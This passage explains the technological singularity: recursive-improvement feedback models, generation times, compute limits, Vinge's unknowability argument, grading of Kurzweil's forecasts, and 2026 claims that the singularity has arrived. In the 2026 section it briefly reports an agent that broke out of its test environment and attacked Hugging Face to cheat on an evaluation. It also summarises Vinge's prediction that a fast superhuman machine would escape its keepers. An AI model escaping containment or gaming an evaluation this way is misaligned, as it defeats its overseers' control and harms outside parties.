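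Two weak loops can combine to produce hyperbolic growth. Suppose, as a simplified example, that software and chip design each have λ = 0.6 and β = 1. Either one alone has r = 0.6, so its growth slows down. But if AI automates both, the research workforce is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. When the two improve together, the workforce grows as A², which doubles the contribution of λ and gives m = 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2. Growth is hyperbolic because m is above 1.

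In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The hardware loops may be stronger, but they are slower because new chips need factories that take years to build.

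According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), when organizations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organization's research is.

### Generation time

The equations above assume that AI improves continuously. In practice it improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that such a process has a finite-time singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, there is no finite-time singularity, however large the improvements are.

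The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published this example in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the work of designing computers. After the first doubling, the designers run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The third doubling takes six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that each round must take at least three months. This is realistic for the largest AI models, as Chan and colleagues report that training runs can last three months or more.

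| Years from start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no value | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |

The two columns are identical until year 3.75, when the first three-month round ends. After that, one reaches infinity at year 4, while the other keeps doubling every three months. This exponential growth, 16-fold a year, is extremely fast but has no singularity. Ord thinks growth in an explosion might well accelerate while rounds get shorter, continue at a high exponential rate once they stop shrinking, and then level off near some limit on intelligence.

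If the gain in each round also increases, growth can be faster than exponential yet remain finite. Li and colleagues study a version of the feedback equation in which improvements reach the research workforce after a fixed delay. Any delay prevents the singularity, and log A is eventually multiplied by r over each delay period. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every six months. This is double-exponential growth, the form Kurzweil preferred.

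Developers may be able to shorten each round of improvement by updating an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Their estimate takes into account the initial boost from automation, the returns to later research and the distance to the limits of efficiency.

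### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" would prevent a singularity. They wrote that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. This is a claim about β in the feedback equation. Estimates from past research already include any braking that occurred, so the objection is strongest if β rises as AI advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, so the dispute is over how much AI improves before then.

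The philosopher David Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for instance in chess ratings. This depends partly on the scale. Ord notes that the Elo rating used in chess is essentially a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning. A logarithmic scale also doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Thorstad's point has more force against a finite explosion, because if usefulness follows the logarithm, a thousandfold improvement is worth only about ten times as much as a doubling.

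The most immediate constraint may be computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens. Expert-level AI that cost no more to run than current models would therefore give the company the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They would all have to share the same hardware to test their ideas.

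Whether this stops an explosion depends on how large the tests must be. Work by Whitfill and Wu, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it lets companies train larger models as well as run experiments with less computing power. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, the constraint is much weaker. Researchers can already make some such predictions, but nobody knows how far the method extends. The problem is close to Nordhaus's question about substitution, with research labour and computing power as the two inputs.

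### How much research AI does now

Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose quickly, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if AI did that 26% instantly and people spent all their time on the rest, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work, unless AI also made people faster at the remainder. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

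OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, and that its researchers were delegating more complex tasks to them. Li and colleagues point out that running time is not the same as effective research labour, and that such figures give no estimate of r. OpenAI also notes that growth in computing power makes the agents' effect hard to isolate, and that human steering still matters.

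Evidence about open-ended research is more limited. The AI Scientist, an automated system, wrote a machine-learning paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Scientific American reported that the system took 15 hours and cost about $140 per paper. It also quoted the computer scientist Maria Liakata, who saw no real novelty in the approach.

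*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced a more demanding test, called a shadow evaluation. Agents work on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result. Because they have already worked on the question, they can tell when an agent has run its experiments correctly but chosen uninformative ones. In the first two trials, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and they completed all the engineering without human help.

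*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are divided over whether an explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which lists the returns to research outside steady growth among the things economists still have to measure. A better estimate of r would also require AI companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

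## What can be predicted before and beyond a singularity

The returns to research affect how fast machines might improve. Vinge thought people could foresee very little of the result.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine Omni. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main passage under *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change nobody could see beyond. He compared it to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As evidence, Vinge, a novelist himself, wrote that a novelist who set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

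Vinge's 1993 essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users could do so together. Interfaces could tie people so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on hardware, and Vinge extended the hardware trend to estimate that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and "within thirty years" sets no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, but so far AI has advanced faster.

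Vinge argued from analogy that lesser minds could not follow greater ones. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A similar step beyond people would open a regime as foreign to us as ours is to animals. Speed alone would not produce such a change. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would exceed the human mind by as much as the human mind exceeds a dog's.

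A weaker player can't predict a chess champion's every move, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and be as good as the champion. But the weaker player can predict that the champion will win and that all the moves will be legal. This argument rules out forecasts of particular decisions, but not forecasts of results or of the limits within which any player must act.

### The black hole comparison

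In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

In his answers, Vinge explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. In this sense the comparison with physics is fair, since general relativity breaks down at a singularity. But relativity's equations show where the theory fails, which no accepted theory of technology does.

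The Omni piece describes a blocked view, which corresponds to a black hole's event horizon, and this comparison works less well. A horizon blocks signals, but people can still infer what lies beyond it. Every forecast relies on inference too, because no signal reaches us from next year. Physicists can calculate what an astronaut would meet just inside a horizon, and they can measure a black hole's mass and spin from outside. If the future were like a black hole, people could work out a good deal about it.

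What a horizon hides also depends on where the observer is. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing its horizon. Likewise, for people whose minds improved along with the machines, the limit of foresight might keep moving ahead, as the horizon at sea does for a ship. In a message that Hanson (1998) posted under the heading *Singularity*, Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for such people. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and because he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. He wrote that a child has grown from an embryo, but that it seems wrong to say the embryo merely passed a horizon.

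### Limits and incentives

Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal human minds, but in 1998 the most frequent complaint was about unknowability. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford observed that superior minds would still be bound by the laws of physics and could not travel faster than light. Bostrom argued that economics would still partly predict how competing agents behave, and that a superintelligence would get its values from its makers unless they blundered. He added that if nothing could be known about what follows a singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a better outcome.

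Hanson attacked the analogy with animals. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can think abstractly and so can follow an explanation of a mind quite unlike their own. On this view, people could understand better minds, though only slowly and in general terms.

Vinge's own essay supports his critics here. It predicts that banning AI would only ensure that someone else got it first. It also predicts that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without them, and that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way to escape. He based these predictions on competition and speed, without knowing what such a machine would think.

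Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past. He even described a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which had extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. By the end, Hanson complained that the concept had become too loose to analyse.

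That complaint seems fair. The milder claim is easier to defend because it rules out so little. It is a reason to distrust detailed pictures of a world run by minds greater than ours, but a forecast based on physics or incentives still deserves to be judged on its merits.

### Kurzweil's record

People might still be able to forecast the events leading up to a singularity, even if what follows it is hard to predict. Kurzweil has the longest record to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Kurzweil (2010) scored his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier tally by Kurzweil.

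Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied forecasts of AI, organised two independent assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. For the first, described in *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The second assessment, of the predictions for 2019, used the same scale.

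| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier tally | 2009 | 108 | 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially, 3 partially, 2 ten years off, 1 wrong |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially, 17 partially, 3 wrong |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | About a third true, a third in between, a third false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% true or weakly true, 10% undecided, 65% false or weakly false |

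The split into thirds is one reader's summary, from the discussion of the first results. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong wrote that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good for ten-year predictions. Kurzweil claimed that 86% were correct, but he included the ones he called "essentially correct".

Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players clipped to a sleeve as fulfilling this. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and phones as computers. He graded a prediction "essentially correct" if it would come true within a few years, because the book made its predictions by decade. Readers of *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier grading, argued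 over whether a microphone built into a phone shows that "cables are disappearing".

The predictions are also hard to count. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one tally and 147 in the next, and Armstrong divided them into 172 statements, so their percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads stayed conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which gave a failed prediction half credit. Many statements also depend on the same trend in computing, so their outcomes aren't independent. Nobody has a good baseline for comparison, because it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a development such as China's economic rise looked in 1999.

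The independent scores are still the better guide, since Kurzweil judged his own predictions using generous definitions. Those scores fell from about as many right as wrong at ten years to about a quarter right at twenty. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* mentions one defence, that he gets the facts right but the timing wrong, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. That would help his reputation as a guide to technology, but not his forecast of 2045, which depends on timing.

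### An explosion with a random date

Some of Kurzweil's errors came from mistaken assumptions. Li and colleagues studied how well a forecaster could do without mistaken assumptions. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies the level of technology A by the same factor, 1 + h. They arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is the growth exponent m minus 1. If ε is 0.39, a value taken from the estimates of Chan and colleagues, an improvement that doubles A shortens the expected wait for the next one to 76% of its previous length.

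Call that factor q, and let w be the expected wait for the next improvement. The time left until the explosion then has

mean = w/(1 − q) and standard deviation = w/√(1 − q²)

Dividing the second by the first gives √((1 − q)/(1 + q)). The wait w cancels out, so the relative uncertainty is the same at every stage. For doublings it is 37%. At the start, when w is 4.5 months, the average time left is 19 months, the same as on the smooth curve, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. After nine doublings the average is 1.7 months and the range is 0.85 to 2.8. The range is narrower in absolute terms, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end.

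This uncertainty remains even when the forecaster knows ε exactly. A forecaster who doesn't know ε faces more, because an ε close to zero puts the explosion very far away. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one of the published ranges for r, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, and the average wait is infinite.

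They also worked out how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. The observer knows the starting rate and how much faster improvements would come in an explosion, sees every improvement arrive, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way. For small improvements the number needed is about

n ≈ 3.19/(ε log(1 + h))^(2/3)

For improvements of 10% this gives about 29, by which time A has risen sixteenfold. The exact minimum is 30.

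| Size of each improvement | Months to explosion (90% range) | Improvements needed to detect it | Gain in A by then | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 17-fold | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 512-fold | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 0.3 |

Progress in many small steps is easier to date and gives more warning. But the observer Li and colleagues describe has an easier task than any real one, because nobody knows what counts as one improvement in AI research, and real observers see product releases and papers instead of a clean series of arrivals. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. They calculate that for a twelve-month response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In their example,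 the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when the explosion starts.

### The declarations of 2026

Several technology leaders have nevertheless announced that the singularity is here. Kahn (2026) collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Altman's at greater length in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

| Speaker | Claim | Nearest sense | What would count against it |
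|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | "We have entered the singularity" | He gave none | Nothing, until he defines the word |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are in it now, and it is gradual | AI surpassing people while life goes on as usual | Little, unless he names an ability and a date |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | It began in 2026 | Science moving too fast for people to keep up | Experts in most fields keeping up |
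| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in its "foothills" | Accelerating change, with the steep part to come | Progress that stays steady or slows |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | The world entered it on 1 January | Faster growth of new businesses | A return to the old trend |

Clark's claim is among the easiest to check, and evidence from mathematics supports it, though that is only one field. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, which mathematicians may need months or years to work through. Clark's version also doesn't depend on a runaway process, because a single large jump in the speed of research could leave people unable to keep up.

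Sign-ups to the Collisons' payments company rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage. These figures show a jump to a higher level, but acceleration would require several rises, each faster than the last. Kahn also reports that one-person firms have risen by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat, so some of the boom may be people working alone who would once have hired staff or taken a job. The Stanford indicators for output and productivity were still neutral in July.

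Musk repeated his claim that month, in reply to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this met only half of his test. The agent had escaped, but it was pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's test is useful because an AI system could pass or fail it, but it measures independence, and a machine could speed up research enormously while doing exactly what people asked.

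Vinge offered better signs to watch for. In 1998 he named lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between industries, and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists. He also expected engineers to give up deterministic design for methods closer to biology, so that people would describe the most powerful systems as they describe animals. This prediction has largely come true, since developers now train their largest AI systems instead of writing them line by line. As a reason a singularity might not happen, he imagined a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, with a run of failed large systems as the symptom. He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His own forecast will have failed if no greater-than-human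 intelligence exists by the end of 2030.

### The Rapture of the Nerds

In spring 1994 a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was already mocking excited talk about the singularity, describing it as the symptom of an illness. The mocking phrase that stuck, usually given as "the Rapture of the Nerds", is often traced to Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. It refers to some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven before the world ends.

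The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the books of Kurzweil and Moravec. The writer feels trapped in a flawed world, expects a new one to replace it soon, and looks forward to living there in a perfected body. In the modern version, the flaw is biology and the new body is a machine. Geraci also argued that such promises win prestige and funding for robotics and AI research.

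The account fits Kurzweil well, since he expects people to transcend "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain" by merging with computers. It partly fits Vinge, who discussed immortality and ended his 1993 essay with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson about God. It fits the feedback equation badly, because Chan and colleagues don't promise salvation, and whether r is above or below 1 has no religious meaning.

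A claim can resemble a religious one and still be true, as Vinge pointed out. He admitted suspecting that he had entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge noticed how strongly he wanted to agree. He remarked that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true, but added that sometimes they are. The resemblance does make the number and confidence of believers weaker evidence, because people may have reasons to want the belief to be true. Anyone judging it should therefore rely on the arguments and measurements instead.

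Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He came to think that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford with Kurzweil among the organisers.

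Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It was more a training business than a university, and IEEE Spectrum reported that it charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for a ten-week course. Vinge spoke there in 2012. The business relied on Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster. *Futurist predictions* records that Diamandis repeated the 86% score and called it "stunning". At the end of 2012 Singularity University took over the Summit and the rights to the name, and in January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
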